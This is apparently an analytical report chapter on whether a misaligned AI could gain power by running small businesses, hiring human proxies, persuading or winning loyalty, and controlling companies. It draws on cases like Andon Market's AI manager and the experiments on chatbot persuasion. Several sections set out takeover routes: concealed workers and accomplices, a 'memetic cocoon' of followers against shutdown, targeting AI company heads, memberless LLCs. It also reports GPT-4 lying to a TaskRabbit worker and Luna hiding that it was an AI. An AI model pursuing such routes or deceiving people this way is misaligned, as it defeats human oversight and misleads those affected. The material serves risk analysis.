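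Rich people also often fail to get the political results they pay for. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. In 2022, a group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting a first-time candidate for Congress in Oregon, who lost the primary. FTX collapsed later that year, and its creditors tried to recover the money it had given away. These are famous failures, so they aren't a fair sample. Spending may influence obscure rules more than elections, where opponents also spend and voters make up their own minds.

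One reply is that an AI can run many copies of itself, each with a small business that interests nobody, instead of building a single large fortune. A thousand businesses that each made a profit of $50 a day would together make about $18 million a year, more than a hundred times the rent on those eight chips.

Something like this already exists as a legitimate service. In Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, Ben Cera describes Polsia, a platform whose agents run small companies for customers. Cera has no employees and claims annualised revenue of almost $800,000 less than two months after launch. Customers pay Polsia $50 a month plus a fifth of their revenue, so about 1,300 subscriptions would produce that much even if none of the companies sold anything. The figure shows that one person's agents can operate many companies at once, but not whether those companies make money.

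Running many businesses does not help if the typical one loses money, as all fifteen of Andon's did. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Each business needs an account and a legal owner, and to buy anything large the AI would have to pool the profits, which would then attract the same attention as any other fortune. But once even one modest kind of business was reliably profitable, closing one shop or winning a lawsuit against it would leave the rest running, and creditors and tax authorities would have to find them one by one.

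## Hiring people to act

An AI with some money could hire people to do physical jobs that software cannot do, such as collecting a parcel, painting a wall or unlocking a shop. An employer can find, instruct and pay workers without meeting them. Robots may eventually do such jobs for an AI, but people already do them for wages, so the AI could act in the physical world without controlling any machines. Hired people can also do things that others expect a person to do, such as having lunch with a councillor.

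### What a human proxy knows

How much a human proxy knows about the AI affects how useful they are and how easily they can give it away.

- An *accomplice* knows that the employer is an AI and knows its aim. An example is a consultant who helps an AI defeat an audit law, knowing that the AI wants to avoid being switched off. The motive might be pay, conviction or attachment to the AI.
- A *partly informed worker* knows that the employer is an AI but not what it is ultimately after. A shop assistant might know that an AI sets the rota and assume it only wants to sell candles.
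- An *unwitting worker* knows neither. A lobbyist may believe that her client is a software firm with human directors. She knows perfectly well that she is opposing the audit law, but she is wrong about who wants this and why.

People can move from one group to another. An unwitting worker who insists on a video call with the boss may find out about the AI within a minute.

### Andon Market

The most complete public trial of an AI as a boss is Andon Market, a loss-making San Francisco shop run by Andon Labs' agent Luna. Andon signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan 2026). Luna also had email, a phone line and a view through the security cameras.

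Luna started by hiring tradespeople. blooloop's *Andon Market* describes how Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they had finished. A contractor built the furniture and put up shelves. Luna then advertised for shop assistants on Indeed and other job sites, and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews, as Good Morning America reported.

Luna interviewed candidates in calls of 5 to 15 minutes, did most of the talking, and offered half of them a job, according to Saporiti in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*. Andon's Lukas Petersson recalled that Luna made some offers after about three minutes but at other times set a very high bar.

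Luna never began an interview by saying that it was an AI. It admitted this only under pressure, for instance when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon's own account, says that Luna kept quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring. It was just as reluctant to tell suppliers, but it told the local press, which considered an AI shopkeeper newsworthy. Luna was only trying to fill vacancies, but some candidates probably finished their interviews without learning that the interviewer was an AI.

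The shop opened in April 2026 with books, games, prints and too many candles. Luna mistakenly decided early on not to staff a busy weekend as planned, then reversed the decision after talking to the team, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. It also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026).

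By August the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Petersson blamed lenient management and poor business sense. An employee had told Axios that the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*). If so, the fall in the balance may understate the shop's losses.

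Total sales are unclear. A screen photographed for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published in December, shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21, which could be sales, the remaining balance or something else. The same screen lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the model behind Luna. Luna had started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the founders had planned to switch to better models as they came out, so the shop's record reflects more than one model.

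Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so that, in its words, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Luna told Sherwood News that it also needs approval for large spending and major decisions, such as changes to opening hours. The trial shows that an AI can recruit people and give them work, but an AI without a company like Andon would still need somebody to run the payroll and answer to the authorities.

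Andon's café in Stockholm has a similar arrangement. Its AI manager, Mona, advertised for a barista, sorted the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Lichtenberg reports that the café then passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, who are among the strictest in Europe, so having an AI manager is evidently not enough by itself to fail an inspection.

### Where an AI can find workers

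Luna found its workers on websites meant for human customers. An AI had recruited someone this way as early as 2023, in a safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, and messaged a worker on the errand marketplace TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers operated the account for the model, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone than that it could act independently.

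RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for AI employers, has also operated since early 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents can book them for errands. In its first weeks, people offered far more labour than agents bought.

No single supplier controls access to labour. A painter who doesn't want to take orders from an AI can refuse, but Luna could have called another on Yelp. A marketplace is a more serious obstacle because it can demand identification and close accounts, though an AI could try another marketplace or recruit through an agency.

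### Why workers are hard to control

The people an AI hires may not do what it wants. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. The principal assigns the work and the agent does it, so here the AI is the principal and the human is the agent. The problem arises because workers have their own interests and also see things their employer doesn't. Either difference alone would be manageable, since an employer who saw everything could pay only for work done properly, and one whose workers wanted exactly what it wanted would not need to watch them.

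Suppose an AI pays someone to deliver leaflets. Throwing them away would save the worker effort worth *b*. The AI catches a cheat with probability *q*, and being caught costs the worker *c*, mostly in lost future pay. A worker who cares only about money will throw the leaflets away if

*b* > *q* × *c*

If cheating saves a worker $60 of effort, and a worker who is caught loses $500 in pay, a 5 per cent chance of being caught makes the expected penalty $25, so the worker gains by cheating. To prevent this, the AI would have to catch more than 12 per cent of cheats, or offer a job worth more than $1,200 to keep. Many people would deliver the leaflets anyway, out of honesty or pride, but an AI that plans to use thousands of strangers cannot count on all of them.

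A distant employer has a low *q*, and one that hires for single errands has a low *c*. Luna, an AI store manager, had cameras and offered steady jobs but still struggled. When one employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). When the same employee announced another trip, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the shop.

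That employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under Luna's own handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days meant a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook had dropped out of Luna's memory, and Luna kept forgiving the lateness. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and Andon's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna's first choice for a replacement had missed the scheduled interview.

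This is better evidence of how long a worker could ignore an AI boss than of an AI firing a human, though headlines called it the first time that had happened. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), another employee said it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews says that workers found the experience "nauseating", which is hard to reconcile with that employee's account or with the clerk who called Luna a "decent manager" in an interview quoted by Slashdot.

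Workers can see things that an AI can't. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked the same clerk to pick it up. He sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended, which was probably good for the shop. At the Stockholm café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and, when the staff objected, suggested a high-speed oven. They had to explain that the eggs would probably explode, according to Andon's account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. An AI that relies on its staff to catch such mistakes gives them a good deal of influence over what happens.

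Human employers face all of this too, and companies with a million employees still function. They use supervisors, bonuses and audits, and an AI could hire a human manager to use the same methods. It might also be better at surveillance than any human boss. When Axios visited the shop, Luna detected from a conversation that a reporter was there. The forgotten handbook and the imaginary coaster are failures of memory and vision, which newer models may not share. When Andon replayed the dismissal with other models, the most advanced reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more.

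However, the conflict of interest between an AI and its workers would remain even if models improved. It would be greatest if the AI wanted something the workers would hate. Anyone who found out could demand money to keep quiet or go to the police, and the AI could hardly ask a court to enforce a contract for secret work against the public.

### How long accomplices can keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a way to estimate how quickly secrets leak in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Grimes wanted to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed hidden. Suppose that *N* people know a secret and each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. In a slightly simplified form of Grimes's equation, the chance that the secret gets out within *t* years is

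*P* = 1 − e^(−*pNt*)

Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets that came out. The lowest estimate came from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 people and about six years, and set the chance of exposure within that time at one half. The simplified equation gives *p* = 0.693 / (30,000 × 6), or 3.9 in a million per person per year. Grimes's full version gives 4.1 in a million.

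The highest rate, about 245 in a million, came from a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 people over six years. Over ten years, the two rates give very different results:

| People who know | Chance of exposure at the PRISM rate | Chance of exposure at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 98% | almost 100% |

(Grimes's full equation gives about 97 per cent rather than 98.) The result for 1,000 accomplices depends almost entirely on which scandal the leak rate is taken from, so the equation is not much use as a forecast. Its inputs are also biased in both directions. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more likely than they are. But his figure of 30,000 for PRISM was roughly the NSA's whole staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme, and using too large an *N* makes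 the leak rate per person look too low.

The leak rate for an AI's accomplices might be higher than either. Many NSA employees believed that their work was lawful and protected their country. Someone who learned that an AI meant to disempower humanity would have a much stronger reason to leak.

Reporting wrongdoing may not be enough to stop it, though. Grimes's third case was the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease developed. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, began objecting internally in 1966. The study ended only in 1972, after the story reached the newspapers.

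The pattern in the table is still useful. At either rate, an AI could work with ten accomplices for a decade with little risk of a leak, but it could not safely tell a large workforce its aim.

### Workers with no secret to tell

In Grimes's equation, *N* counts only people who know the secret. Applying the equation to a company with 10,000 unwitting workers, at the PRISM rate, would give a 34 per cent chance of exposure within ten years, even though those workers can't leak an aim they don't know about.

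The AI's staff can notice that something is odd, such as a director who never appears in person or spending on campaigns that do nothing for the firm's sales. How often they notice depends on how well the AI hides, how curious they are and whether anybody takes their suspicions seriously. The three scandals Grimes studied do not provide a rate for this.

People sometimes work for a political operation without knowing it. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign whose operators ran a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff. *The Record* reported that the operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that some of the campaign's claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

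This is good evidence that a concealed employer can get people to do politically useful work. It is weaker evidence that an AI could, because the operators were human and could rent offices, open accounts and turn up in person if anyone grew suspicious. It also can't show how often such fronts succeed, because the ones that stay hidden are missing from the record.

Hiding the real purpose from workers also makes them less useful, because they work toward the purpose they have been given. A public relations consultant who thinks that a software firm wants more customers may sensibly advise it to drop an unpopular campaign against audits. The AI would have to overrule her without a convincing reason, or split the work into tasks so narrow that her judgement no longer mattered, and then check each one. An accomplice who knew the real purpose would need less supervision, but would be one more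 person who could reveal it.

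## Persuasion and loyalty

People may also help an AI because they agree with it or are fond of it, and neither motive costs the AI any wages. An AI that could create such feelings at will would need less money, and its accomplices would have less reason to give it away. It might also win votes, or a minister's signature. These are separate achievements, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Four things need keeping apart:

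- *Changing an opinion* means moving what somebody thinks about a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage.
- *Manipulation* means influencing somebody by getting round their reasoning instead of appealing to it. The word describes a method, so an attempt can fail and still be manipulation.
- *Winning lasting loyalty* means that somebody keeps acting for the AI, at some cost to themselves, long after the conversation.
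- *Persuading an office-holder* means getting one particular person, such as a bank regulator, to take one particular decision.

Researchers have measured changes of opinion in detail and manipulation to some extent. They have hardly measured the other two at all.

### How far chatbots move opinions

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent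 of GPT-4o's effect remained.

People are harder to persuade about their choice of candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Support among the more than 2,300 American participants moved by two or three points out of 100, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. About a third of that shift remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point, so even this small shift is large for a campaign. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which many voters probably had no firm view.

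People talked to an AI in both sets of experiments, but neither showed whether a skilled human would have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

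The team contacted its participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### What made them persuasive, and what it cost in accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, giving models information about the participant made them only 0.43 points more persuasive, though many people fear an AI that tailors its arguments to each person. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points. Developers' own later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in that training were 3.5 points apart.

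The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Models and instructions that produced more checkable claims per conversation generally persuaded more. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in Canada, where a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised stated voting support for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when they told it to avoid facts.

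The AI probably beat the champion debaters by making more arguments rather than choosing better ones. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then had eight hours of coaching.

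Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. In the *Science* experiments, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this fell to 62 per cent when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Vargiu and Nai note that in the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

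The false claims seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Participants in the debating experiments were also bad at spotting falsehoods, so being suspicious did little to protect them. The first result may be more useful to a misaligned AI, which could argue against an audit law using only true statements and pass every fact-check.

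### From a shift in opinion to votes

Suppose that an AI wants to win a referendum in which 5 million people vote. The votes it gains are roughly

votes = *N* × *e* × *s* × *r* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of voters, *e* is the share who have the conversation, *s* is the immediate shift in vote choice, *r* is the share of that shift that lasts until polling day, and *c* is the share that rival persuaders cancel. We can set *s* to 2.1 points, the rise Lin and colleagues measured in people saying they would vote for Kamala Harris after talking to a chatbot that supported her. The value of *r* follows the one-month result, and the other values are assumptions.

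| Assumption added | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| Every voter has the conversation on polling day | 105,000 |
| Only 5 per cent of voters have it | 5,250 |
| They have it a month early, and a third of the effect survives | 1,750 |
| An equally good rival chatbot reaches half of them | 875 |

If all 875 people switched sides, the margin would change by 1,750 votes. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but an AI can seldom know in advance which election will be that close.

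The same formula gives a larger figure, about 42,000 votes, if the AI talks with half the electorate, has no rival, and achieves the 5-point shift that Lin and colleagues measured for Mark Carney in Canada. The number of voters reached and the presence of a rival affect the result far more than the AI's eloquence does.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot is also expensive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including that expense, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, the $15,515 that GPT-6 Astra ended up with in its simulated vending business would be enough to persuade between 210 and 320 people. The paper concludes that chatbots do not yet threaten democracies much because it is hard to get enough people to talk to them, but that this could change.

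An AI that millions of people consult would already have their attention, but talking to them about politics isn't enough to persuade them. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot that answered questions from the official guide to the November 2024 referendums. The voters learned more, but the chatbot had no clear effect on how they voted or whether they reported voting. Macdonald (2026) reports a similar result for a Canadian chatbot that explained the parties' positions. To persuade people, the AI would have to take a side, and users or journalists who compared its answers might notice.

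Opposing campaigns could each easily find an AI model to argue their side. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 12,988 participants, the models never refused to argue the side they were assigned. Competition between campaigns would protect voters less if both rented the same model and that model favored one side. The model could then argue slightly worse for the other side, and the losing campaign might blame its own message instead of the model.

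### Getting people to act

People's opinions don't predict their actions well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after a conversation averaging seven minutes. The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

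However, the models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, but mostly got signatures from people who already supported it.

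Donations followed a similar pattern. In the contest with professional fundraisers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either.

A signature or 21 pence is also a very small favour. None of these experiments shows that a person would hide a server for an AI or lie to an employer for it.

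### Manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to study an AI's use of manipulative techniques separately from their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal such as promoting a risky fund. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

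In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, and 8.8 per cent did when it wasn't. But the extra manipulation often made no measurable difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups was associated with more. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, so they don't show that a particular technique worked or backfired.

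Success in one field did not predict success in another. The model did best with investments and worst with health, where in one comparison it did worse than the cards. Results in India also differed from those in the two Western countries. An AI that had learned to sell funds to Americans might therefore not win over Indian voters. A company that tests for manipulation in one setting, as its safety policy may require, learns little about manipulation in other settings.

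### Loyalty to a chatbot

The best-known display of loyalty to a model involved GPT-4o, which many users found unusually warm. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some users described losing a friend or a partner. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

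The campaign shows that attached users can delay a model's removal, but not that GPT-4o sought their help or that they would have supported some other goal it had. People can also campaign to keep a product because they like how it writes.

A few people have already acted on behalf of chatbots. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was a person. He said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, and he invited one to his home to talk to it. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* collects posts by users whose chatbots, often GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas. Some users spread prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, and some campaigned for AI rights.

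*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how persuasive an AI would need to be to take power, treats cases of people becoming attached to chatbots as proof that existing AI can "hack" people. It says that some users have wrecked their lives for nothing but a feeling of historical importance, and concedes that these users are probably more likely than average to be mentally ill. The cases show that this can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does, because they leave out people who became attached and told nobody, and may include jokes, role-play and posts written by the chatbots themselves.

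Nobody has a reliable count of people who have become attached to a chatbot and acted on its behalf. The closest figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could greatly change estimates of something this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false cases. Even among the users it correctly flagged, few may have done anything for the chatbot.

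Who an AI's followers are may matter more than how many it has. A commenter on the essay imagines a likeable AI that brings together a handful of talented people and encourages them to win over a politician or discredit its opponents. Judging from posts they had seen, the commenter adds that the young engineers and security specialists who would be most useful seem surprisingly resistant to attachment, and that most of the devoted users were older, about four fifths of them women.

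### Persuading one person in office

An election campaign can succeed by slightly shifting the views of many people, but an AI that needs a particular official has to change one person's mind substantially. An average over thousands of strangers gives little idea of whether it could. In the debating experiments, 48 per cent of the participants who had opposed a statement supported it after talking to the AI, but changing their answer had no consequences for them. An official may have a public record to defend, advisers who disagree and a career at risk. Officials also tend to know their subject, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller with better-informed participants, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0.

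On the other hand, the AI could choose its target from thousands of officials and talk to that person every day for years. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first choice. They already expect AI to turn out well, people are biased towards things they helped to create, and their companies' models write software that runs almost everywhere. The essay offers no evidence that an AI has influenced any of them this way, and no experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade people who hold real power.

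Lemoine's case is a partial test of whether an AI can gain influence by winning over an insider, since he worked at the company that could have switched LaMDA off. Google rejected his claims, suspended him and then dismissed him. But he was an engineer, and a chief executive would have been harder to suspend.

### The memetic cocoon

A *meme*, in the word's original sense, is an idea that spreads from person to person. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay on an online forum, describes an AI that surrounds itself with human support before it tries to gain physical power. In this scenario, the AI understands people and politics very well, but would risk detection and shutdown if it tried to seize infrastructure. It can't escape by copying itself, because it needs so much computing power that it can run only in a few large data centres. It is allowed to talk to the public.

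One argument is that a misaligned AI seeking power should first make people unwilling to switch it off. It would offer devoted followers something like a religion. It would tell more sceptical people that the religion is a useful metaphor for a partnership that is making everyone richer. It would lead the most calculating people to conclude that it is going to win and that they had better join it. The more sceptical groups would have a reason not to disillusion the more credulous ones. As the movement grew, politicians would hesitate to attack the AI because that would mean attacking its followers. The AI would turn to robots, factories or weapons only after it had gained this protection.

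The author is "very uncertain" but roughly scores how far the conditions hold, with 10 most favouring the threat. Long-term planning and the ability to influence people each get 3, and the protection that a movement already gives any AI gets 2. The highest score, 8, is for how unthinkable it would be to shut AI down altogether, but this reflects how many people depend on AI rather than loyalty to one system.

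The plan depends on a long period in which AI can sway crowds but can't yet take power more directly. It also depends on one AI being far ahead, which the author scores at 2. If several AIs were capable of a takeover, one of them would probably try something quicker. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so a movement around one model would have to compete with the others for followers.

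The experiments make it more plausible that a misaligned AI could recruit supporters. AI is best at getting action from people who already agree, so it could start with existing enthusiasts instead of converting opponents. Keeping them looks less plausible, because support that fades within months would need constant renewal in public, where the company and its critics could watch. GPT-4o had real, vocal followers, who kept it in ChatGPT for about six months.

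### Shifting values in the open

An AI with unusual goals might not need to hide them. *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI that wants the world to contain more red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design an attractive logo, invent slang and make videos, as people with odd enthusiasms do now, rather than plot for years to seize everything. Human tastes in things like moustaches, opera and rock and roll change all the time, so there is no reason to think an eloquent AI couldn't shift some of them.

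The post argues that an AI may well expect to gain more by influencing human culture than by trying to take full control. If it has a one in a thousand chance of controlling the whole future, its expected share of the future is 0.1 per cent. If it can reliably shift 1 per cent of human culture towards its goals, its expected share is about ten times as large. The comparison assumes that the influence lasts and that the AI's goals can be partly achieved. An AI that must avoid being switched off, for example, gains little from a 1 per cent improvement in its reputation.

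Decay would also be less of a problem for such an AI than for a campaign, because people would talk to it again and again. Suppose that each conversation shifts an opinion by *s* and that a share *r* of the accumulated shift is left by the next one. The total then levels off at

*s* / (1 − *r*)

If 40 per cent of a conversation's effect is left after a month, the total effect of monthly conversations would level off at 1.7 times the effect of one. At the same rate of decay, about 81 per cent would be left after a week, so weekly conversations would level off at about five times the effect of one. That would turn a 10-point shift into 50, which is hard to believe. More likely, each conversation adds less than the last, but nobody has measured how much less over years of daily use.

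Whether this would be a disaster depends on the AI's goal. According to the post, everyone may be better off if people enjoy the new symbols and the AI gets its stripes. But an AI that wanted people to spend all their time making stripes could destroy much of what they valued without taking over. By the definition used here, people would be disempowered only if they lost the ability to change course. An open campaign leaves them free to argue back, at least until the AI influences whether they listen to anyone else.

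### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* doubts that AI will become superhuman at persuasion soon. Persuasive people have long tended to have more children, so evolution has had a long time to improve the skill. There was no comparable selection for skill at advanced mathematics, so machines had more room to overtake people there. The same history presumably made people wary of persuasion, since those who believed every flatterer would have done badly.

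The AI's victory over champion debaters partly refutes the commenter's argument. At human speed and length, the AI only matched the debaters, which is roughly what the argument would predict. Its advantage was the ability to write 300 words in under a second, which evolution could not give anyone. That advantage applies to text, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested strangers typing to each other, not friends, coworkers or a politician in a room.

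The commenter also says that feedback on persuasion is slow. An AI learning mathematics can check a proof in seconds and try again. Opinion surveys take minutes, which is still fast enough to learn from, and Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to pick the most persuasive reply. This raised the persuasiveness of openly available models by 2.3 points, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6. Loyalty takes months or years to show, and an AI that frightened off a minister might not get a second attempt.

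Another commenter suggests that an AI could practise on simulated people instead. But DeepMind found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently. So an AI could become very good at persuading simulations and still misjudge real people.

There may be a low limit on how far any conversation can shift opinions. If the trend in the *Science* experiments held, using a hundred times more computing power in training would add just 3.2 points. The newer models that faced the debaters moved opinions by about 14 points, less than the 15.9 that the team had earlier estimated for a chatbot combining every method. The two studies had different designs, so this doesn't prove that persuasion has plateaued, but opinions are not yet moving by 40 or 50 points.

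*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that an AI would not need to be more persuasive than the most persuasive humans have been. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities, and an AI could back many ambitious people at once and drop those who failed. This is a fair answer to the view that we would be safe if AI persuasion never exceeded the human level. But many others tried to take power and failed, and the three who succeeded also had armed men. An AI backing dozens of candidates would also have to hide its role in every one of their careers, or persuade the public not to mind.

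## Companies and legal status for AI

Andon Market's AI manager needed Andon Labs to sign the lease and employ the staff, because software cannot legally be an owner or an employer. An AI trying to pay lobbyists or back a candidate would also need somebody to hold its money and sign its contracts. An *AI-run company*, a legal entity in which AI makes the day-to-day decisions, could hold the money and sign the contracts.

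### What legal personality gives

*Legal personality* is the capacity to have legal rights and duties of one's own. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, gives the usual list for a corporation, which can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and be punished for crimes. Companies also generally outlive their members, so a lease remains valid after the founder dies. Most have limited liability, so creditors can take the company's assets but not its owners' houses.

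A being has *moral status* if its interests count for their own sake. This is separate from its legal powers. A newborn has full moral status but cannot sign a lease, and a company can sign leases even though closing it down does not wrong it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly distinguishes natural persons from corporate ones, which exist because a state created them. A legislature can therefore decide whether AI may run companies without first deciding whether AI can suffer.

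No AI has legal personality, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The paper cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and made the airline pay. An AI that manages a company does not need legal personality, because the company already has it.

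### Companies without members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way for software to control a company with no human owner. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement, the company's rulebook, under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
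3. The member transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The member resigns.

A model law that many American states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override. If the agreement did so and gave a program control of the LLC, the program would control its property and contracts, even though no statute made the program a legal person. If a state required the LLC to have a member, two LLCs could meet the requirement by owning each other.

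Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, think this stretches the statutes too far. The 90 days give a dead owner's heirs time to find a new member, which suggests lawmakers saw a company without members as a temporary accident. It is also odd for an agreement among members to stay in force when the company has none. A judge who cared about the rule's purpose would probably side with the critics.

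Lynn LoPucki's article *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) made the case for this danger less dependent on Bayern's reading. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) reports that LoPucki examined several jurisdictions and concluded that companies under algorithmic control were already possible under existing law. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. A company can move to another jurisdiction if the rules tighten, and jurisdictions that compete for registration fees have little reason to tighten them. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because having nobody to imprison is the greatest advantage there.

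For an AI seeking power, LoPucki's point about ignorance matters more than whether a company can have no members. A member who signs whatever arrives by email is nearly as useful to the AI as having no members, and a court is much less likely to question the arrangement. In March 2025 the US Treasury also stopped requiring domestic companies to report their real owners, which removed one way for American authorities to find out who is behind a company.

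### Argentina's draft

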